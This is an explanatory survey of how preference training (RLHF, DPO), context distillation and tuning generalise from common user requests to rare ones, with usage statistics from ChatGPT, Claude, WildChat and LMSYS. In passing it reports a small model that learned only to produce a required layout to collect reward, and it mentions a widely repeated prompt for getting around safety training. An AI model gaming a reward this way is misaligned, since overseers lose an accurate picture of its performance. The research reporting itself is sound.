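# Whether preference training generalises from common user queries to rare inputs

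## What preference training is and what counts as a rare input

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two or more answers to a request is better. Developers apply it late, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large amount of writing, and it accounts for much of the difference between a raw text predictor and a chatbot. The judgements cover a particular set of requests, which developers mostly draw from what people already ask or seem likely to ask. Whether the good behaviour extends to requests that hardly anyone sends depends on how the training works and on what "rare" means.

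### From predicting text to answering requests

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. In this first stage of training, called pretraining, each update shifts the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to make the actual next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage more probable. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026).

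A prompt is the text a person gives a model, and a base model simply continues it. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base answered George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties and a note about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through preference training and related stages, named Bush, gave his years in office and stopped.

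People can still get useful work out of a base model by writing a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer they want. A few-shot prompt does this with worked examples. For instance, it might give several English sentences, each followed by a French translation, and then one more English sentence. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, typically with 10 to 100 examples per prompt. On the trivia test TriviaQA, the model got 64.3% right with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so the user has to supply the examples again every time.

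Supervised fine-tuning puts some of that guidance into the parameters instead. People write good answers to sample requests, and training makes those answers more probable, token by token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this as the first of three steps in building OpenAI's InstructGPT, and their recipe became standard. They hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts at this step.

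### Comparisons, scores and a penalty for drifting

The second step collects comparisons in large part because picking the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. As Lambert points out, the winner of a pair only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

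Pairs become scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice. It gives each answer a number and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two numbers:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers and $r$ is the score. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being chosen. If one answer scores 2 points higher, people should choose it 88% of the time, and if it scores 4 points higher, 98% of the time.

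The reward model is a network, usually itself a language model with a new final layer, that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out that single number. Its training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. In words, the scores should make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The InstructGPT reward model learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts. The judge need not be a person, either. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe the now common variant in which another AI system supplies some or all of the verdicts.

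The third step is reinforcement learning, and it runs as a loop. The training program draws a prompt from a stock, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 customer prompts here, without any human labels. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

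where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the supervised model it started from. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without a brake the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. These three steps together are reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

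Rafailov and colleagues also found a shorter route, direct preference optimisation or DPO. The objective above has a known best solution, which makes it possible to express the reward through the model's own probabilities, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ up to a term that cancels within any pair. Putting that expression into the reward model's loss gives

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

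Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the winning answer in a pair more likely relative to the losing one. It makes larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO does not require a separate reward model or new answers generated during training.

Preference training is now one stage among several. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or code, developers can reward correctness directly. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained this way instead of with RLHF, because every prompt in its training set allowed such a check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these later stages, says that builders of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning. Preference training is still used where answers can't be checked this way. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, puts RLHF last and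 uses it for open-ended quality. Companies usually repeat these steps, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating the preference data, the test prompts and the reward models. A kind of request that was missing in one round can therefore be added in the next if someone notices the gap.

### Why frequency sets the weight

Every formula above is an average over prompts. Sort the prompts into kinds, let $p_k$ be the share of kind $k$, and let $J_k$ be the average result (reward minus penalty) on that kind. The whole objective is then

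$$J = \sum_k p_k J_k$$

and each kind counts in proportion to its frequency. Suppose one kind makes up half of the prompts and another makes up one in a thousand. Raising the average score on the rare kind by 0.5 adds 0.0005 to the total, and so does raising the score on the common kind by 0.001. An enormous improvement in one place is worth the same as a barely visible one in the other.

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that in pretraining, too, the expected update from a fact is proportional to how often that fact appears in the training text.

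A model may still be good at rare kinds of request. The sum describes what training rewards, but what the model does on kind $k$ depends on parameters that all kinds share, so practice on common requests changes the answers to rare ones, for better or worse. *Rufus-Air* reports that RLHF on an unfiltered set of prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of assistant conversations, noticeably reduced other abilities, including coding. It then used the 75,815 prompts that passed a filter. The weighting also weakens somewhat as training proceeds, because pairs that the model already orders correctly contribute less and less to the update, so pairs still in the wrong order make up a larger share of it.

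Developers don't have to use a plain average of the loss. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) instead uses the loss on whichever group is doing worst, because ordinary DPO might overlook minorities. This helps groups that someone has labelled in the data but does little for kinds of request that nobody has thought of.

### The ways a request can be rare

Almost no long prompt repeats another word for word, so an input counts as rare when few requests are of its kind, and that depends on how requests are grouped.

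The most obvious kind of rare input is one about an uncommon topic, such as a rare disease, the procedural rules of a lower court, or a holiday in a region with little presence on the web. A model may fail on such inputs because it lacks the facts, which preference judgements are poorly suited to supply, or because it has the facts but handles the request badly. Badhe and colleagues, who study missing knowledge, cite a test in which open-source models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs.

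Wording and format vary independently of topic. People ask ordinary questions in dialect, in slang, or as the first line of a document they want finished. Badhe and colleagues report that models do worse on Indian languages typed in Latin letters than on the same languages in their own scripts, even where the models appear to have captured the meaning. Language also varies, and is often the most unevenly distributed of these features. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data, for example, was English.

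An ordinary request can also arrive in an unusual situation, such as the fortieth turn of a conversation or the middle of a task in which the model is operating other software. Preference data contain few examples of these situations because labellers, according to Lambert, normally judge only the final reply in a conversation. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 10,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs (about 4%) in the DPO data for OLMo 3, an open model, come from conversations of several turns.

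Some rare inputs combine common elements in unusual ways. Requests for lists of films, questions about the 1930s and questions about France are each common, but InstructGPT performed worse when a single request combined all three. A message that switches between two languages is a similar case, since a model may handle each language well on its own. There are so many possible combinations that no dataset can include more than a small fraction of them.

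### Rare in training, rare in use, and adversarial

A request can be rare in the training data, rare among what users send, or both. The day after a major event, for example, many people ask about it, but the training data contain nothing on it. Other requests are common in the training data but rare among users. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on two large public collections of language tasks. Those collections lean towards classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers nearly four times out of five.

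Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, build the distinction into the mathematics. They write $\rho_{\text{label}}$ for the distribution of prompts behind the reward model's comparisons and $\rho$ for the distribution on which the finished model faces evaluation. Their upper bound on the damage from a faulty reward model multiplies its typical error on its own training data by a factor for mismatch, and the part of that factor due to prompts is

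$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\sum_{x} \frac{\rho(x)^2}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}}$$

The sum runs over all possible prompts, and a prompt adds most to it when it is common in use but scarce among the labelled prompts. Suppose one kind of request makes up 10% of use, and use and the labelled prompts are otherwise matched. If that kind also makes up 10% of the labelled prompts, the factor is 1. The factor rises to about 1.35 if the labelled share is 1%, and to about 3.3 if it is 0.1%. With no labelled prompts of that kind, the bound gives no guarantee. The bound is an upper limit, and real errors may be well below it. The factor depends on the gap between use and training more than on rarity itself, so a request that is equally rare in both does not raise it. Such a request also adds little to the average error, even when the model serves the person who sent it very badly.

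An input can also be rare in one stage of training and common in another. Computer code made up a tiny part of the InstructGPT preference data, but the web text used to train GPT-3 contained a good deal of it. Success on a coding request therefore shows that instruction-following generalised to a subject the model already knew something about. It is weaker evidence of generalisation to subjects that are rare at every stage. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) warns that a model trained with DPO may fail on a new type of prompt because the reward implicit in its probabilities does not generalise.

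Adversarial inputs differ from rare inputs. An adversarial prompt may consist of common words, and most rare requests come from people who aren't trying to make the model misbehave. Finding a prompt that causes misbehaviour proves that the failure exists but doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) keeps the two apart by fixing a distribution of prompts, then estimating the probability of severe behaviour under it. An average failure rate offers little reassurance against a determined attacker, because the attacker chooses the prompt.

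### Where the failures come from

A made-up example shows why the rare part of use deserves attention out of proportion to its size. Suppose that 90% of queries are of common kinds and fail 1 time in 1,000, while the other 10% are of rare kinds and fail 1 time in 20. Out of a million queries:

| | Queries | Failure rate | Failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common kinds | 900,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 15% |
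| Rare kinds | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 85% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.59% | 5,900 | 100% |

The average failure rate, 0.59%, isn't representative of either group. Removing every failure on the common kinds of input would lower it only to 0.5%, whereas halving the failure rate on the rare kinds would lower it to 0.34%.

The result depends on the assumed fiftyfold gap between the two rates. If the rates were equal, the rare tenth would produce a tenth of the failures, and it would produce half of them if its rate were nine times the common one. The gap in real models therefore has to be measured, which is difficult because the rare tenth is a long tail of many kinds of request. A random test of 1,000 queries would find about six failures, about five of them from the tail and quite possibly all of different kinds. The count also gives every failure equal weight, although a wrong dose for an uncommon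 illness is worse than a clumsy birthday poem.

### Two questions

Preference training may make careful prompting less necessary. A base model often needs worked examples before it does what the user wants, while a preference-trained model may do it when simply asked. This might be true only of common requests. For rare ones, a developer might still have to spell out the task, give examples or specify the form of the answer.

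The other question is how far reliability on common queries carries over to rare ones. A model can attempt an unusual task without special prompting and still get it wrong much more often than a common one. Ease of use and reliability require different measurements, and progress on one is poor evidence about the other.

A few hand-picked examples from the InstructGPT results gave early hints about how preference training generalises to rare inputs. The model answered questions about code and followed instructions in French, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. GPT-3 needed more careful prompting for the same tasks. But InstructGPT often replied in English to prompts in other languages. It also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training set contained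 too few questions with false premises for the model to learn to reject them.

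## How training takes over the work of a prompt

A developer who has found a good prompt can move its effect into the model's parameters through a method called context distillation. In the simplest form, the developer puts a long instruction in front of many requests, has a model answer them, and then deletes the instruction. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining requests and answers makes those answers more probable without the instruction.

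*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the method used at the AI company Anthropic. The prompt ran to about 4,600 words and held fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The models could read 8,192 tokens at once, so the prompt left room for only about 1,500 tokens of other text.

This early version didn't use generated answers. The researchers put the prompt in front of existing text, half of it ordinary pretraining data and half of it from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. At every position they recorded which next tokens their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, considered most probable. They then trained models that did not see the prompt to give the same probabilities, by minimising

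$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is the text that follows it, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training.

Context distillation trains a model to respond as it would if it had the prompt, which is the behaviour a developer wants to keep. Fine-tuning on the prompt's text would instead teach the model to produce that text. Suppose the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given this prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that texts tend to begin 1, 2, 3, which doesn't make it likely to start with 64.

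Askell and colleagues found that the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests, although people who chatted with both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. Cutting the prompt from fourteen conversations to one made the model less preferred by about the same amount. With the full prompt, larger models did better on questions about harm, even though none of the fourteen conversations showed the assistant turning down a harmful request. But the prompt did not reduce the effect of odd spacing and punctuation on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Such formatting changed the scores far more than the prompt did.

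A prompt is present for every request, however strange. Distillation trains a model without the prompt to match the prompted model only on average over the text $X$ that the developer picked, so the two may diverge on requests unlike anything in $X$. Broad pretraining text gives some protection against this, more than a short list of requests does. Similar methods remain in use. Anthropic has made training data with temporary system prompts. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write replies based on a given belief, then trained other models on those replies with the belief left out of the prompt.

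### How much prompting InstructGPT's training replaced

RLHF starts from comparisons, unlike context distillation, which starts from an existing prompt, so finding out how much prompting RLHF replaces takes an experiment. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT against GPT-3 with and without a few-shot prompt.

Most of InstructGPT's training prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of it on OpenAI's website. Labellers had to write prompts to train the first version, because people rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3. Among the customer prompts used for the reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% asked for ideas and 8.4% were chat. Rewriting made up 6.6%, summaries 4.2%, classification 3.5%, questions about a supplied text 2.6% and extracting information 1.9%, and the rest were labelled "other".

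The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). Two of the researchers then spent an hour each searching for a prefix that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and used the reward model to choose among their four candidates. GPT-3 did better with the chosen prefix before every request, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points).

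In the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section, a preference rate $p$ corresponds to a score gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 1.7 for 85% and 0.9 for 71%. By this estimate, the prefix closed roughly half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and training closed the rest and made the prefix unnecessary.

A single prefix for all requests is a fairly weak form of prompting, and a prompt written for each task might have closed more of the gap. But Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, presumably in whatever form they had found to work, and the results hardly changed. Training did not always give an advantage either, since the versions of GPT-3 trained on public task collections, with about a million examples each, did only about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix.

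The researchers also hired labellers who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original group. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the labellers predicted those of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they had learned from. Both results show that the training carried over to new judges. But the requests came from the same mix as before, so the results give little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of request.

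On rare inputs, Ouyang and colleagues offered only remarks about code and languages other than English, both scarce in the training data. They suggested that the model had learned a general notion of following instructions, but they did not measure its performance in either area. Their printed code example shows a smaller difference between the models than it appears to, because InstructGPT's answer wasn't quite correct and GPT-3 answered the same question about half the time without any special prompt. GPT-3 evidently had some of the ability already, and training made the model use it more consistently.

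### Matching a tuned model with 1,000 examples, or with none

RLHF on the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. Since so little extra training can change a model's behaviour so much, it may mostly bring out abilities the model already had. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with people.

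To test it, they fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. Human judges rated the resulting model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the model on 20 prompts whose formats were unlike any in the training set. It failed to do what the prompt asked in 4 of them (20%), compared with 6 of 50 (12%) in a random sample of answers. They took this as a sign that the model generalised well. But with only 20 prompts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, so the result is compatible both with no loss on unfamiliar formats and with a failure rate several times higher. The model was more clearly weak on harmful requests, for which the training set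 had only 13 examples. It gave unsafe answers to 4 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did without training altogether. Their prompt, called URIAL, has 1,011 tokens and never changes. It describes a helpful and responsible assistant, then gives three worked examples in the manner of a chatbot, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary. They tried it on 1,000 requests and had OpenAI's models score the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The average scores were:

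| Base model | Simple template only | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

Both tuned Llama models had gone through RLHF, while the tuned Mistral had only supervised fine-tuning. Much of URIAL's effect came from the style of its examples. Llama-2-7B scored just 3.18 with examples in a plainer style.

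In the same paper, Lin and colleagues took answers from a tuned model and checked how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's token at each position. The base model ranked it first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining differences mostly involved style and caution, in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and were larger near the start of an answer.

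These figures probably make training look more superficial than it is. At every position the base model sees the tuned model's answer so far, so the test shows that it can continue a good answer that another model has begun. Across three pairs of models, between 5% and 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. That is 10 to 14 tokens in a 200-token answer, and a single one can determine the rest of the answer, as when an answer opens with "sorry" and, as usually happens, goes on to refuse.

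URIAL also did less well on a different test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) used MT-Bench, in which each request has a follow-up. On the opening request, base models with URIAL came close to their official tuned versions but matched them only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The base models did significantly worse on the follow-up, possibly because the example conversations in the prompt each have only one exchange.

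Prompts have coverage gaps, just as training sets do. The 1,000 training examples used by Zhou and colleagues included no dialogue, and adding 30 handwritten conversations greatly improved the model's ability to hold one. A prompt has less room for such additions. When Lin and colleagues added five examples to URIAL, one of them about safety, Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but its scores for every other quality fell.

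### Whether tuning only brings out what is already there

Later work supports only part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared two kinds of training, each with 1,000 examples. One model learned from the general chat examples used for LIMA, and the other from examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The task-specific training did far better on its own task. If the base model had needed only a chatbot's style to show what it could do, the general examples should have worked about as well.

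Part of the dispute comes from loose terms, because "knowledge" and "format" have no agreed measure. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose one. They ask how much information someone must add to a model before it performs a task well enough:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

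Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the required score and $P$ is any computer program that can use the model. The measure is the length of the shortest such program that reaches the score. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, so all three are measured in the same unit. URIAL's 671 words take up roughly 4 kilobytes. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit on it.

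Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated these lengths for mathematics, translation and instruction following. Pretraining first made strong scores possible, but getting a base model's best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After further training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. On this account, pretraining supplies most of the ability, and later training greatly reduces how much a user or developer has to specify. That fits the InstructGPT result, in which training improved the model's responses more than a prefix did.

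However, the measure gives little information about rare inputs, because the score is an average over a chosen distribution of inputs. A short program can reach 90% while failing on every uncommon input, if those make up a tenth of the total. All three tasks are also common. A task that is rare in both pretraining and later training might still need a long program, which would require a detailed prompt or new training data.

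Tuning also changes what a model does well. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) measured how well models predict human behaviour. Base models did better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison, and the gap grew across generations of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The average differences were small, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) between 0.07 and 0.14, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. But they persisted across prompt formats, which suggests that tuning changed more than the models' style. Imitating how varied people would respond is a fairly unusual task for a model, and tuning appears to have made models slightly worse at it.

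*Represented but misread* (2026) examined models' internals to explain a similar decline. From the middle of the network onward, swapping the internal representation of a text between a base model and its tuned version did not change the resulting judgement, so training had left the representation largely intact. In some models, including Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think, less of the relevant information was available where the model gives its answer. A tuned model might likewise hold an uncommon fact but fail to use it.

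### Training and prompting for the same behaviour

Wu and colleagues compared training with prompting more directly in October 2026 by aiming both at the same behaviour in ten open models of between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. The behaviour was a belief about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable. For each of six beliefs, they trained every model on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, then gave it a questionnaire in which each item offers six replies, one per belief.

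After training, the models chose the reply that matched the belief 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points more often on kinds of question the training hadn't covered. Stating the belief in a prompt instead raised the figure by 6.7 to 21.4 points, using the best of five prompts for each model. The fuller prompts also had an advantage because they described some of the patterns that the questionnaire measures. Both methods changed behaviour on other tasks too. For example, models trained to believe they were incapable more often answered "I don't know" to questions they could answer correctly. Prompts reproduced such effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. In the other two, both with Qwen3-8B, only training had the effect.

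Prompting therefore came close to training in this experiment, but the two did not generalise in the same way. When Wu and colleagues controlled for how similar each reply was to the training text, the effect of training remained and the effect of a persona description in the prompt almost disappeared, so training had also affected replies that did not resemble its examples. The original setting was a conversation with a counsellor. Under a standard assistant prompt or no system prompt, the effect of training was still 44% to 88% as large.

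The evidence from reinforcement learning is more mixed. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) gave the base model Qwen2.5-7B five different instructions, such as to think step by step, write a plan first or recall relevant knowledge. They used each instruction either without training or during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. The base model averaged 40.6% across five tests without any instruction. The instructions alone lowered that to between 26.1% and 40.2%, while the five trained models averaged between 44.0% and 47.6%.

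The trained models still received their instruction during the tests, so the experiment measures what training adds to a prompt but doesn't test whether the prompt could then be removed. An instruction's effect without training was a poor predictor of its value in training. The instruction to give examples scored lowest without training, at 26.1%, and highest after it, at 47.6%.

The gains were mostly on tasks similar to the training data. Averaged over the five trained models, the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 55.6% to about 70%. The average on HumanEval+, a coding test, was 72.6% both before and after training, though some models improved and others got worse. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, got worse. After training with the planning instruction, it got none of the mathematics problems right because it had learned only to produce the required layout, which earned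 half of the reward.

These experiments compare prompts with supervised fine-tuning or with training on rewards for checkable answers. None of them used preference training, so their numbers may not apply to RLHF or DPO.

A better prompt can still help a model that has already been tuned. Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda (2025), in *PRL*, used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, to write prompts for another copy whose parameters stayed fixed. Across seven text classification tasks, accuracy averaged 82.1% with these prompts, against 75.6% and 78.3% with two sets of instructions written by people. The improvement over the better human instruction varied by task, from 95.8% to 96.3% for sorting film reviews into positive and negative, but from 68.1% to 76.9% for separating subjective from objective sentences. The second task had more room for improvement,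 and its labels are perhaps harder to guess from a short instruction.

As training went on, the prompt writer often began to include worked examples, although the reward did not require them. Few-shot prompts, which base models depended on, can evidently still help a tuned model. *RLPE* (2026) extends this work by training a model to write or revise prompts after reading records of another model's attempts. Both methods need many examples of the same task, and Batorski and colleagues typically ran theirs for 48 hours on two graphics processors for each dataset. That may be worthwhile for a company with a recurring task, but it doesn't help someone with a single unusual request.

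## Which requests the preference data cover, and what more data adds

A model's response to an unusual request depends on what it learned from other requests in training. How often this happens depends on what users ask and which requests developers have collected judgements for. Both are hard to observe because AI companies keep most conversations and nearly all preference data private, and the public datasets come from specific groups of users. Still, companies and universities have published enough data since 2023 to compare the two roughly.

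### What people send

OpenAI has published the broadest description of what users ask for. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher read them. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice and tutoring, made up about 29% of use throughout the period. By mid-2025, writing and seeking information each made up about 24%. Two thirds of the writing requests were for changes to text the user had supplied. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, mathematical calculation for 3%, and games and role play for 0.4%.

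ChatGPT's consumer plans received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 0.4% of them is roughly 10 million a day.

Other services have a different mix of requests. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) used Anthropic's Claude models to summarise a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, then grouped the summaries by similarity. Building web and mobile apps made up more than 10% of conversations, and several kinds of writing, research and education each made up 6% to 10%.

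Two public collections show other mixes of requests. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish what they typed, and gathered 1,039,785 conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. In a sample of these, 61.9% of the English opening requests asked for creative writing or help with writing. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published a million conversations from a free website where visitors could try out and compare 25 models. They sorted 100,000 of the English conversations into 20 groups, of which five were about code and software and three consisted of unsafe requests.

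Some of the variation comes from how requests are classified. The WildChat researchers' classifier labelled 6.7% of English opening requests as coding, whereas Tamkin and colleagues found coding in 15% to 25% of conversations in every dataset they compared, including WildChat. They also noticed that WildChat contains many requests to write prompts for image generators, and that people on the LMSYS site often tested what the models could or would do. A developer who treated either collection as representative of ordinary use would misjudge which requests are rare.

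The mix of requests also changes within months. Chatterji and colleagues report that between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT use, seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, and technical help fell from 12% to about 5%, perhaps because programmers had moved to other tools. Making and analysing images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports a media share of 7.8% after the release of a new image generator in April 2026.

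Some changes in what users ask about last only days. Anthropic (2026) found in its June usage report that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A developer who sampled requests only in May would collect few tax questions.

Most of these figures describe people chatting. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it probably undercounts business and technical requests. Anthropic's June report warns that chat transcripts no longer capture all use of its models, because many sessions are now long tasks that the model does largely on its own.

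### Languages

English made up 53% of the turns in WildChat, followed by Chinese with 13% and Russian with 12%. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, English made up 78%. Zheng and colleagues counted 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zhao and colleagues list 65. For their own dataset, WildChat, Zhao and colleagues counted a language only if it appeared in more than 100 user prompts. If they applied the same rule to LMSYS-Chat-1M, most of the 154 languages had at most 100 prompts each in a million conversations. Some of the 154 may also be errors, because automatic detectors mislabel short messages.

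ChatGPT's users write in English less than either collection suggests. By June 2026, more than half of its active users mainly wrote in another language, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Among languages with at least a million active users, the shares of Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had grown the fastest since July 2023.

### Copies, scripts and the long tail

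A million conversations may contain far fewer than a million different requests. Two of the 20 groups in LMSYS-Chat-1M held many near-copies of a single template, which Zheng and colleagues suspected came from automated scripts. In WildChat, one prompt for getting around the model's safety training appeared 3,903 times, from 211 users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studied a later, larger version of WildChat, removed 677,000 conversations that came from 3,099 internet addresses, an average of more than 200 each. It also used only conversations from before September 2024 because of huge unexplained spikes later on.

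A semantic cache stores a model's answers and returns one when a new request is close enough in meaning to an earlier one, so how often it finds a match is another rough measure of repetition. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) reports that a stored answer was available for 55% of requests to write code, 45% of questions about software documentation, 12% of chat requests, and between 6% and 10% of financial, legal, medical and other specialised questions. Those specialised questions made up a quarter of the traffic. A failed match doesn't prove that a request is of a new kind, though. For example, two questions about the same drug may need different answers because the patients differ in age.

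To measure the tail, researchers have to decide what counts as one kind of request. Anthropic matches conversations to O*NET, a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation. In its November 2025 data, it found more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that this share had fallen to 19% by February, partly because coding had moved to other products and more casual users had signed up. Among requests developers send through Anthropic's programming interface, the ten most common tasks made up 33%, up from 28% in August 2025.

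Almost every task in the February data had also appeared in an earlier sample. But the list of tasks is fixed in advance, so a strange request is assigned to whichever existing task fits it best. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that a few million conversations include nearly everything people ask for. Chatterji and colleagues used even fewer categories, 24 for topics and 333 in their most detailed scheme.

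Clio builds its groups from the conversations themselves and finds thousands of them, including dream interpretation, running a tabletop role-playing game and modelling traffic flow. To protect privacy, it discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, so the rarest requests don't show up. The analyst also chooses the number of groups. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a continuous spread without clear boundaries, so there is no correct number of kinds to discover.

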